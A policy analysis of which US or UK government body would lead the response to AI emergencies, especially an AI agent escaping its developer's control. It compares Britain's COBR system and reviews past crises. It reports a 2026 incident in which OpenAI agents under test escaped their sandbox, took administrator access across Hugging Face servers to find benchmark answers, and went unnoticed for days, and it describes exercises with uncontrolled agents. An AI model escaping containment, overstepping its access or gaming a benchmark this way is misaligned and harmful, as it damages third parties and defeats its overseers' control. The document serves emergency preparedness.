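Homeland Security did get a risk assessment from a research center that RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI alongside asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It calls the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and reports little evidence or rigorous modeling for estimating it. Its suggestions for AI are mostly about prevention and oversight, such as monitoring systems after release and keeping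 the ability to roll them back. A table in the report lists response and recovery as "not applicable" for AI, on the grounds that the possible pathways and outcomes are so uncertain.

This is a weak reason not to plan. Uncertainty makes it hard to decide how much food or equipment to stockpile, but officials can decide who will take the call about an escape without knowing how likely one is. Willis and colleagues themselves found a use for response planning against supervolcanoes, whose largest eruptions they expect about once in 15,000 years. They advised governments to develop plans where the evidence is adequate and to adapt planning where uncertainty can't be resolved. Since they wrote, rogue AI agents have broken into companies, so planners now have some incidents to work from.

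In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues found that AI was missing from the National Preparedness Report, FEMA's regular review of how ready the country is for disasters. They called for AI emergency response plans, triggers for using them, and drills. Two years later, the government still has no public plan of this kind for AI.

The drafters of an AI annex would have to choose a trigger for responding to a loss of control, and it would be hard to agree on one. There is no set threshold for an emergency, and Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk. Experts also had no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best.

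### What an AI annex could contain

The annex would first need a scope narrow enough to exclude routine AI failures. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice may do real harm, but the President doesn't need to appoint a lead agency for it. The annex could cover the four kinds of emergency described at the start, but only when they threaten national security or need several federal agencies to act together.

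The trigger should depend on events that a duty officer can check quickly. For example, a developer can usually say whether one of its agents is running on somebody else's servers, but finding out whether a model is capable of escaping takes research. Officials also shouldn't have to wait for damage, because by then the agent may have made many more copies of itself.

A trigger this sensitive would sometimes produce false alarms, so activation could have two stages. In the first, any of the main agencies could call the others' duty officers together without anyone's approval. The second would start the full response, including a coordination group and a senior official to run it. A false alarm would then take up only a few hours of a few people's time.

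The table shows one way to assign the leads.

| Type of emergency | What would start the first stage | Who leads first | What happens if it gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled attack | An attack or a credible threat in which AI plays an important part | Homeland Security, while the FBI investigates | Homeland Security keeps the lead |
| Theft of a powerful model | The developer finds that someone has probably copied the weights | The FBI, with support from the intelligence agencies | Homeland Security takes over if someone uses the model in an attack |
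| Loss of control | An AI system is running where its developer can't shut it down | The agency the President has named, or Homeland Security if there is none | FEMA coordinates relief while the first lead keeps looking for copies |
| AI-driven AI research | A developer reports that its models are improving faster than it can test or secure them | The White House, with advice from CAISI and the NSA | The lead for the resulting emergency takes over |

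The hardest choice is who should lead the response to a loss of control, since each candidate is weak at one or more of the five jobs. Homeland Security is the fallback because HSPD-5 gives it the default role. A President who didn't want it to lead would have a reason to choose someone else before the emergency.

AI-driven research may never get past the first of the phases into which FEMA's planners divide an emergency, the phase before an incident. That phase includes a period for dangers that officials can see coming, such as an approaching hurricane. For a nuclear threat with some warning, FEMA expects agencies to model the likely effects, hold calls with industry and find out whether a crime is involved. Agencies could do much the same if a developer's models were improving dangerously fast, although their forecast would be far less reliable than one for a hurricane.

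Handover rules matter because the first description of an AI emergency may be wrong. In the test case, the FBI might start by investigating an apparent theft and learn an hour later that the AI agent had copied itself. The annex could keep the first lead agency in charge until a senior official at the next agency accepted the job and everyone on the call knew the time of the change. The developer and the cloud companies should be able to keep using the same phone number, so they wouldn't need to follow the argument over who leads.

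An AI annex could also list the relevant laws, as FEMA does at the back of the nuclear annex. The list should show what each department can order a company to do and where nobody has clear power. The 2022 Act requires Homeland Security to recommend to Congress any extra authorities that agencies need to carry out the catastrophic-incident strategy. Listing the gaps would be a good start on those recommendations.

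The public part of the annex should include the leads, the triggers and a way for companies to get in touch. Methods for finding or disabling an agent could go in a classified part. The nuclear annex is public even though some of the policies behind it are classified, so the government can name the leads publicly and still keep the methods secret.

Finally, agencies would need to practice. The 2022 Act gives FEMA one year to hold an exercise after Homeland Security adds the catastrophic-incident annex, and the AI annex could adopt the same deadline. Somani and colleagues also recommend that developers write clear escalation procedures and train on them regularly. A joint exercise could use the test case and start without notice on a Friday evening. The developer might deliberately call the wrong agency to test how long the warning takes to reach the right one. A cloud company and at least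 one foreign government should also take part, because some of the hardest phone calls would be with organizations outside the federal government.

### Whether an annex would be worth writing

An annex would not let anyone order a shutdown. FEMA states that the nuclear annex creates no new authorities, and the same would be true for AI. But the nuclear annex organizes existing powers, such as the NRC's legal power over the reactors it licenses, while an AI annex would have only partial powers and voluntary agreements to organize. An AI annex could still save time, because the lead would know which department to ask for an export letter or a warrant. It would make very little difference if a cloud company refused to cooperate.

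The NRF may also not be the right place for such a plan. Its emergency support functions mostly manage consequences, such as by helping states feed people and restore power. FEMA's planners assume that states have run out of capacity, and even in the nuclear annex they leave out some of the preparations that agencies would make against an imminent terrorist threat. A response to an AI emergency might do the most good at that stage, while the threat is still imminent.

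The nuclear annex does, however, connect relief work to the effort to stop the source. When a crime is suspected, the FBI sets up a command post near the scene and can activate a national group that keeps its investigation and the relief work from interfering with each other. An AI annex could similarly coordinate the people searching servers with those helping the utility. Drafters could also add a companion annex on prevention, since federal planners treat prevention and response as separate areas. Both annexes would need to name the same lead for a loss of control, or it would again be unclear who is in charge.

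An easier option is to rely on the cyber response system and add AI to it. In NIST's slides *AI Incident Response*, officials ask whether AI incidents are really different and whether existing guidance is sufficient. They plan to write separate guidance on misuse and malfunction, which suggests they think cyber guidance covers only part of the problem. Somani and colleagues similarly consider ordinary security tools such as firewalls essential, but think they may not be enough to contain an out-of-control system.

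This is a good reason to keep the annex short. It could leave hacking investigations and work on the victims' networks to the agencies that already lead them, and add only the missing roles, such as assessing the model. But it should not depend too much on the unfinished National Cyber Incident Response Plan. CISA based the draft partly on directives that the White House then put under review, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience* points out.

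Any written plan for AI will also go out of date quickly. FEMA took seven years to replace the 2016 nuclear annex, and the fourth edition of the NRF is now seven years old. An annex could be wrong within months if it named particular officials, given the past year's turnover at CAISI, or if it used a benchmark score as a trigger.

Most of this is avoidable. The annex could assign jobs to offices and keep names and phone numbers in a separate list that someone checks every month. Its triggers could describe what an AI system has done, which will stay relevant longer than a test score. Small corrections don't have to wait for the four-year review. FEMA made two to the nuclear annex in June 2023, the month after publishing it. The choice of lead would need review at least once a year, and sooner if Congress gave one agency power to order a shutdown.

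## How Britain assigns the lead: COBR and the lead department

Britain assigns a lead department in advance for many kinds of emergency, as an AI annex would do for AI emergencies in the US. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and the cabinet, keeps a list of "lead government departments", the ministries responsible for planning for and managing particular kinds of emergency. If an emergency is too big for one department, ministers meet in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, or COBR. Britain also has a rule for when nobody is sure which department should take charge, a situation that Washington handles badly.

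### Who leads, and who calls COBR

*The Amber Book* (2025), a UK government handbook, sets out how central government manages crises. Police, fire services, councils and hospitals handle most emergencies without ministers. When they need help from central government, a lead department coordinates it. This is usually the department that already makes policy on the subject, so the Treasury leads if critical financial services fail. The lead can change as the work changes. For example, the environment department leads the response to serious floods, and the local government department leads the recovery.

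A lead department's duties are much like those in PPD-44, and it also answers to Parliament for the response.

Either the lead department or the Cabinet Office can decide that an emergency needs COBR. The Cabinet Office then advises the Prime Minister's Office on whether to call a meeting. The guidelines suggest COBR for emergencies that affect the whole country or several sectors, that are too much for the lead department to coordinate, or that differ greatly from what planners expected.

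Suppose the test case happened in Britain, with a British developer and utility. On Friday night it might meet only the guideline about unexpected events, since the utility might still be serving its customers. But under British law, an event that "may cause" serious damage to human welfare is an emergency, so officials wouldn't have to wait for a blackout.

The Prime Minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the lead department's secretary of state usually chairs COBR. The chair has to set aside their own department's priorities and hear every minister who attends. Officials normally meet first to identify what ministers need to decide. COBR has no fixed membership, so no department is disadvantaged by lacking a regular seat, as Commerce is at the NSC, but someone would still have to remember to invite the right departments.

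During a COBR response, the lead department keeps working on the cause of the emergency and its main effects. The Cabinet Office runs the meetings, tests departments' plans and tries to resolve their disputes.

### COBR's decisions and ministers' powers

COBR has no legal powers of its own. When ministers meet there, they meet as a cabinet committee, so their decisions bind every member of the government. If COBR agreed to disconnect the agent from the utility's network, the energy secretary would have to support the decision or, by convention, resign. But a cloud company wouldn't have to act until a minister used a power that Parliament had granted, or a court made an order.

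Government planners distinguish between emergencies in which ministers coordinate the response from COBR and the most serious ones, in which ministers direct it from there. Even then, ministers are directing the government's own response, and their authority over companies depends on the law.

The broadest law is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Part 2 lets the government make emergency regulations if an emergency is happening or about to happen and existing laws aren't enough. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, but they last for up to 30 days, and Parliament has to approve them within about a week of receiving them. On its face, Part 2 could support an order to shut down servers if an AI agent threatened the power supply. It would be harder to use if the agent had only rented some servers, because the government would have to show that serious damage was likely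 enough to justify the regulations.

### When it is unclear who leads

Sometimes an emergency changes so quickly that the list of lead departments doesn't settle which one should lead. The Amber Book gives the example of a fuel shortage that leads to public disorder. In such cases, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister's Office on which department should lead, and coordinates the response itself until one is chosen. If it isn't clear which senior official is responsible, the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, fills the role until someone else takes over.

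These rules would be useful in the test case, which could look like a theft, a cyberattack and a loss of control within a few hours. British officials can rely on the Cabinet Office to step in, but the nearest American equivalent, Homeland Security's default role under HSPD-5, is no longer reliable.

Britain has changed its approach to the very worst emergencies since COVID-19. The health department was the lead for pandemics, but COVID-19 also closed schools, borders and workplaces. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, recommended abolishing the lead-department model for preparing for "whole-system" emergencies, which affect most of the government and society at once. The inquiry wanted the Cabinet Office to lead that preparation and check that other departments were ready.

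The government accepted only part of this argument in the Amber Book. The Cabinet Office now leads the response to a whole-system crisis, but a lead department still owns the risk, and the two share the planning. This might work for AI if the lead department understood the models and the Cabinet Office made sure that the energy, health and transport departments had plans too. Otherwise, the inquiry's criticism suggests, a department that knew a lot about AI could write a good plan for studying an escaped agent and a poor one for keeping hospitals open.

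COBR is also meant for the urgent phase of a crisis. For the long period after the first phase of COVID-19, Boris Johnson set up one cabinet committee to decide strategy and another to carry it out. Similar committees would suit AI-driven AI research better than a series of COBR meetings, because ministers might have to watch a developer for months without knowing whether an emergency had begun.

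### Who has been responsible for AI

Until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had the main responsibility for AI. In autumn 2023 DSIT set up a Central AI Risk Function to coordinate efforts to reduce AI risks, according to the House of Lords Library. The British government commissioned Somani and colleagues' RAND study of loss-of-control emergencies.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of major risks, would include loss of control over AI. Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that DSIT's AI risk register already included such scenarios. The national register treated AI as a "chronic" risk, a medium- or long-term challenge. That label may be fair for many of AI's effects, but it is a poor guide for a duty officer responding to a report that an AI agent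 is out of control.

In another question, DSIT was asked how it coordinated preparations for a loss of control across the government. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister, Narayan (2026), described work by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, and a fund of up to £27 million for research on making AI follow human goals. The minister didn't identify any arrangement for coordinating departments. One may have existed, but the minister would have had an obvious reason to mention it.

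Prime Minister Andy Burnham then abolished DSIT. He moved AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office, science and technology to a renamed business department, and telecoms and online safety to the culture department, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on July 22. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had considered DSIT's creation one of the few reorganizations with a clear logic, because it brought related policies together.

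Kanishka Narayan became a minister for AI who attends Cabinet. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from a committee chair, lists Narayan at both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* says Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister, while the taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary and Narayan.

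The taskforce's remit is to improve public services and help the economy grow, though its name may suggest a larger role in emergencies. In September it gained a security adviser from AISI (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The adviser gives it a useful link to the people who test models, but advising on security is a much smaller job than leading a response.

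On November 30 Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, with the Prime Minister as its chair. The same day, he quoted to MPs a letter in which AISI said, with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He also told MPs that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The committee will deal with AI's opportunities as well as its safety (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). It could prepare for an emergency, but the announcement doesn't put it in charge of one.

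### Which department would lead now

None of the announcements between July and November names a lead department for an AI emergency. The Amber Book's general rules point to the Cabinet Office. It is responsible for AI strategy and AISI, so it is the most likely lead by the usual test of policy responsibility and expertise. If officials disagreed about the lead, it would coordinate the response until the Prime Minister's Office chose a lead department. So the Cabinet Office would probably be in charge at first, even if another department took over later.

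The choice could depend on what the agent did. If it were mostly damaging the power grid, the energy department would have a strong claim to lead, because it leads on disruption to the energy network. If the main task were finding copies of the agent on rented servers, the Cabinet Office would have the better claim.

A Prime Minister can easily assign a lead department, but the assignment can soon go out of date. In a written statement on December 17, 2025, Starmer (2025) moved responsibility for severe space weather, such as solar storms that disrupt electronics, from the energy department to DSIT. Seven months later, DSIT no longer existed. If the Cabinet Office's list also assigned AI emergencies to DSIT, officials would have needed to change that entry too.

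If the Cabinet Office led, the people who understand the model would be close to the people running the response. The department's COBR Unit keeps watch around the clock, and AISI could help its staff understand a call from a developer. AISI could then study the agent while the energy department and the National Cyber Security Centre helped the utility. The Foreign Office would work with the Cabinet Office in communicating with other governments.

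But the Cabinet Office would have trouble being neutral, because it would be coordinating departments while also leading on the subject they disagreed about. Its AI Taskforce promotes the technology, so the energy secretary might suspect it of being too slow to recommend a shutdown. The Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation* notes that Louise Haigh, who heads the Cabinet Office, also leads a new branch of the Prime Minister's office in Manchester. Haigh could chair COBR, but might have too much else to do. Burnham could chair it instead, which would at least separate the chair from the lead department.

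Britain's one recent emergency involving AI came in late November, when an attack led the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and welfare benefits, to take several online services down. *British government takes services offline following 'cyber incident'* (Martin, 2026) reported that the department was working with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reported that Burnham called the attack AI-enabled, although Downing Street said only that its speed and nature suggested the use of AI. The case suggests that Britain would treat an AI-enabled attack much like any other cyberattack. It helps little in predicting who would lead after a loss of control, because investigators would be looking for the AI agent as well as repairing the damage.

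### Missing powers over AI companies

The British government would face many of the same legal problems as Washington. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reported that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" involving AI. According to Whittaker's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the centre recommended a law that would let the government demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models in a crisis. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, and the leading ones would take part in regular exercises.

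The think tank's claim is slightly too broad, because ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act. But they would have to draft the regulations under pressure and defend a novel use of the Act, so the regulations are a poor substitute for a power written for AI. They also wouldn't help officials learn about an escape.

A parliamentary committee reached a similar conclusion more than a year later. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Companies don't have to report incidents or give AISI access to their models. The committee also found too little control over models that companies use internally before release. The agent in the test case came from such a model.

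The government has changed its tone but has not committed to these powers. In March, Narayan told Parliament that ministers would legislate on AI where evidence showed serious gaps. After OpenAI agents broke into another company in July, the chair of the Commons science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee on September 23 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

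The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could fill part of the gap. Part 4 would let the Secretary of State issue directions for national security, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026). The bill also covers data centers and essential services such as energy and water, so a minister might be able to direct a data center hosting the agent. Data centers and essential services would also have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Prime Minister's Office doesn't list AI developers among the businesses the bill would newly cover, and the bill had not yet passed on November 30.

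Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers, or the AI systems running in them, in an AI emergency. Computer Weekly reported that ControlAI, a group campaigning for stricter regulation, backed the proposal. These powers fit the third job in the test case better than any available to an American department, but ministers would still need a way to stop the agent's account without closing a whole data center.

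None of these powers would apply to every company that mattered, because most developers of the strongest models are in the United States and China. If an American company's AI agent were running on British servers, COBR might be able to get those servers shut down, but it would need the US government's help to get information from the developer.

### What the United States could copy

The most practical part of Britain's system to copy is its rule for when the lead is unclear. A President could order, in a sentence or two, that one office coordinate any AI emergency until the White House has named a lead and that lead has accepted the job.

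The President could also copy Britain's list of lead departments and include an entry for AI. PPD-44 already allows this for incidents outside the Stafford Act. The government would have to check the list after every reorganization, as the abolition of DSIT shows. Parliament can question a lead department's secretary about the whole response, and Congress could do much the same if the American lead were a cabinet secretary.

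Creating a standing crisis unit would take more work. Britain's COBR Unit watches for emergencies, prepares for them and supports the meetings held during them. In the United States, the Situation Room, Homeland Security's operations center, the NSC staff and FEMA divide these jobs. The President could put a small combined unit in the White House, although the cap on NSC staff would limit its size. Or FEMA could supply most of the people, as long as the unit had a direct route to someone who could get a presidential decision. That would keep the people managing the response close to the President without making the national security adviser coordinate everything.

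Collective cabinet government would be much harder to copy, because British ministers are jointly responsible for decisions in a way that American cabinet secretaries are not. But an American system can settle a dispute quickly without collective responsibility, as long as the President is available and willing to overrule a secretary.

British law also makes it easier to move powers between departments. Parliament usually gives a power to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department, and the Prime Minister can reassign most of the work without a new law. Congress usually gives powers to a particular department or official, so a President couldn't abolish the Commerce Department and move its export controls to the White House the way Burnham abolished DSIT and moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office.

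The US could still get some of the practical benefit. Moving CAISI's senior officials to the White House, as is reportedly planned, would resemble AISI's move to the Cabinet Office. If those officials shared a duty roster and an operations room with the people coordinating emergencies, the government could start assessing an escaped agent as soon as the developer called. But CAISI would need many more people to offer the same help as AISI over a long weekend.

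## Whether unclear authority causes delay

Most arguments about who should lead assume that the government loses time when nobody knows who is in charge. That is plausible, but a slow response can have other causes, and naming a lead agency would fix only some of them. In the test case, the government could lose time in four ways:

- The warning reaches the wrong office. The developer calls a contact at Treasury on Friday evening, and nobody tells the FBI or CISA until Saturday.
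- Agencies dispute who decides, as CISA and the FBI might over disconnecting the utility's network.
- The people deciding lack information, or the clearance to see it, as the utility's engineers might if the NSA's report were classified.
- The people deciding lack the power to act, for example when a cloud company refuses to shut down a server.

If everyone knew who was in charge, fewer warnings would go to the wrong people and disputes would be easier to settle. That would help less with missing information, and it wouldn't create any legal power. Showing that unclear authority causes delay therefore requires evidence that confusion about who was in charge slowed the response, not just that the two occurred together.

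### Katrina, H1N1 and COVID-19

Hurricane Katrina is the usual example of harm from unclear roles. By 2005, Homeland Security was using HSPD-5 to send its own "principal federal official" to major incidents, although the Stafford Act already provided for a federal coordinating officer. The principal federal official reported to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the coordinating officer reported to the President. Roller writes in Domestic Preparedness that the official after-action report described conflicts between the two as a significant contributor to the massive loss of life. Congress criticized the overlap, and the government soon cancelled the principal federal official program.

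Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff named a principal federal official on Tuesday, August 30, 2005, the day after Hurricane Katrina reached land. The House committee that investigated the response concluded that he should have done so three days earlier, on Saturday. Those three days measure the delay in filling the job, and rescuers may have lost much less time.

Other failures probably caused more deaths. The mayor of New Orleans ordered a mandatory evacuation less than a day before the storm arrived. The levees then broke, most of the city flooded, and wind and water knocked out the phones and radios that responders needed. Many people probably drowned before a quarrel between two federal officials could have delayed the response. Roller's summary may therefore put too much blame on unclear roles, although rival chains of command must have made the following days harder.

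It was fairly clear that the Department of Health and Human Services led the response to the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, but the department had no confirmed secretary when the outbreak began. Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano used the HSPD-5 role to speak for the government until the Senate confirmed Kathleen Sebelius as health secretary. Health officials didn't answer to Napolitano, and according to Roller, the after-action report noted coordination problems as a result.

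The arrangement can't have caused much delay, because Sebelius took office two days after the government declared a public health emergency. The vaccine shortage did more damage, since most doses arrived after the autumn wave of infections had peaked. The H1N1 response is better evidence about vacancies than about unclear authority. An annex that named CAISI or CISA as lead would have the same problem if the agency had no permanent head when the emergency came.

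The COVID-19 response is the best example of a change of lead during an emergency. The health department led the federal response from January 2020. In late February President Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the White House task force, and in March FEMA took over the lead, about two months after the first confirmed American case. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk programs, citing unclear roles among several longstanding problems.

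But much of the time lost in those two months had a technical cause. The first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty, so most public laboratories couldn't test for the virus during much of February. Hospitals then ran short of masks and other equipment, partly because countries around the world were trying to buy them at once. An earlier handover might have put FEMA's supply experts to work sooner, but FEMA couldn't have repaired the test.

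The handover also complicates the case for naming a lead in advance. Planners had good reason to choose the health department for a pandemic, because it had the doctors and the legal powers. But by March the government also needed an agency that could move supplies around the country.

All three cases involved confusion over roles, and reviewers were right to criticize it, but none shows that unclear authority was the main cause of delay. The cases are also a better guide to the second week of an AI emergency than to its first night, because officials in a pandemic have days or weeks to sort out who does what.

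### The response to Mythos

The first warning about Mythos reached the government quickly in April 2026. Anthropic briefed senior officials before it released the model, a person close to the matter told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the briefings had included CISA and the Commerce Department. Bessent met the bank chiefs on April 7, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, also attended, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). It helped that many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting, and that Bessent could invite them without anyone first having to settle who led on AI.

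Access to the model was a bigger problem. Two weeks later the NSA was using Mythos and CAISI was reportedly testing it, but CISA, which advises power companies and banks, still didn't have it, although more than 40 companies and other organizations did. Cairncross and Treasury were each negotiating wider access for civilian agencies.

Unclear authority may have caused this delay, since two offices were negotiating for much the same thing. Axios could not establish why CISA was behind, but gave turmoil and cuts at the agency as another possible reason. CISA's acting director had just told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Naming CISA as lead would have strengthened its claim to the model, but it would still have needed Anthropic's agreement and staff with time to use the model.

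By then, Bessent and Cairncross disagreed about where their jobs began and ended, and Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure, Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, based on conversations with officials. Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* quoted Bessent telling an audience in New York that he was "one of the point people on our AI policy". A company could not have told from that remark who the government's main contact was.

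### What delayed the executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, eight weeks after Bessent met with the banks. Some of that time went to deciding which agencies would do what. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, reports that Commerce officials and national-security aides fought over who would evaluate new models, in what one person called a "knife fight". Officials from several departments then spent weeks negotiating the wording, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

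Other factors contributed to the delay in the same weeks. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) also blamed Trump's summit in China, which took up officials' time and may have led the White House to hold off on a decision. Officials also disagreed about how far the government should go. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested that new models might go through an approval process like the one for drugs, and colleagues quickly walked the idea back.

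It also wasn't settled which models the testing program would cover. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), it was unclear whether a company that gave the US government early access to a model could still share it with allies that wanted to run their own tests. Both questions would have needed answers even if one department had been in charge from the start.

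The last delay had little to do with who would lead. The White House called off a May 21 signing ceremony for the AI executive order about three hours before it was due to start. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks had phoned Trump that morning, worried that voluntary reviews could turn into a licensing system. Trump signed the order 12 days later. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft leaked in May, though the maximum time for government access had fallen from 90 days to 30.

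Bessent and Cairncross were fighting over their roles, but they were on the same side in this argument. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* lists both, along with Susie Wiles, among those who saw Mythos as a national-security emergency. Sacks and his allies in venture capital were mainly worried about holding back American companies. A clearer division of labor between Treasury and the National Cyber Director might have produced a draft sooner, but Sacks could still have made the call.

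Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute the problem to the lack of any reliable process for working through disagreements about advanced AI. They warn that when an AI cyber threat arrives, the government will have only what a White House under heavy pressure can put together quickly. Their explanation fits what happened in May better than the absence of a designated lead does. A lead agency can bring a dispute to the President, but it can't stop the President from changing course after a phone call.

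The disputes also seem to have done less harm after the signing than some observers expected. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* warned that politicking over which agencies would lead each part of the work could undermine the order. Trump gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary testing framework, and the White House finished it in August, at most a few weeks late.

How long officials take to draft a policy is weak evidence of how quickly they would respond to an emergency. Nobody expected the order to stop anything that night, so officials had time to argue. In June, the export-control letter to Anthropic took only about a day, even though Bessent and Cairncross still disagreed.

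### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The July incident was much closer to the test case. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced, on a set of problems called ExploitGym. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected their test environment to outside code libraries, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of the intrusion to an internal-only research model.

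In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several clusters of its machines. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The public accounts give a fairly good picture of when the companies found out, and a much thinner one of the government's part.

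| Date in July 2026 | What happened | Who in government knew or acted |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Agents try to break out of OpenAI's test environment | No sign that anyone did |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, whose staff detect and stop them | The FBI heard before OpenAI made the connection |
| 16 | Hugging Face publishes a post about the attack | Anyone who read it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe | No known change |
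| 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its agents were involved | No known change |
| 21 | OpenAI announces its role | Anyone who read it |
| 23 | Press reports ask about the federal response | The White House is monitoring the incident; the FBI declines to comment |

The warning reached a suitable office, the FBI, which investigates cyberattacks. The FBI had already heard from Hugging Face when OpenAI got in touch about the attack, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) also reported that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

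Most of the delay occurred inside OpenAI. The company says it found evidence of its agents' involvement on July 20, eleven days after they first tried to break out. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had realized on July 16, after reading Hugging Face's post, which was still a week after the first attempt. Axios found that warning signs had appeared weeks before the breach. Even if everyone had known which agency was in charge, that agency could not have responded to an escape that OpenAI hadn't noticed.

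A better-informed government might have shortened the delay a little. When the two companies compared notes, Hugging Face reported that it had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation. Someone who recognized that name could have called OpenAI. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found the name or whether the FBI ever saw it, but this was a gap in information. An investigator who worked closely with CAISI would have been more likely to close it than one who had never dealt with an AI developer.

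It is less clear whom, if anyone, OpenAI told in the US government. Its first public account (OpenAI, 2026) lists steps it was taking, such as tightening its own controls and working with Hugging Face, but doesn't mention notifying any government. The technical report names outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike and two AI research groups among those who helped, but no federal agency. OpenAI may have called officials privately. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, IAPS asked whether the company had internal rules for reporting such incidents to law enforcement or government, and whether it had followed them.

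Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident by July 23. The same day, the FBI declined to comment for *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). "Monitoring" could mean that one office was coordinating several agencies, or that a few people were following news reports. The difference would have mattered a great deal if the agents had still been breaking into other companies. But Hugging Face had stopped them ten days earlier, so the government never had to make an urgent decision that agencies could fight over.

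OpenAI's recovery suggests how long officials might have waited for reliable facts. On July 19, the day of the alert, agents were still gaining control of machines inside the company's research network. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models by July 23, then found another version and shut it down on July 29. If officials had asked on July 23 whether everything was off, OpenAI could have mistakenly but honestly said yes.

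Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models hacked real systems during testing. So the July incident probably wasn't isolated, and in future cases the first delay may again be the time a developer takes to notice.

### What exercises have tested

Exercises let officials practice for a situation that didn't arise in July, in which the agents are still spreading and the government has to make a decision. The RAND exercise closest to the test case is Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of it, which began in spring 2025.

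Each run lasted two hours. Participants played members of the NSC's Principals Committee, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. The scenario then moved forward a week, when investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that no one controlled and that were spreading through computer systems worldwide. At each stage, the group had to recommend a response to the President.

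Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they favored a forceful response that would deter it from moving against Taiwan. If an AI agent was acting alone, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They couldn't do both, so they considered it very important to find out quickly who was responsible. They also identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

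Participants in RAND's exercise also thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down infected systems, which they tried to do in every run. They wanted experts who could study an AI model at short notice, a way to coordinate with the companies that owned the machines, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. RAND's analysts drew seven key issues from the discussions, and none was about which agency should lead. Most concern a lack of information or power.

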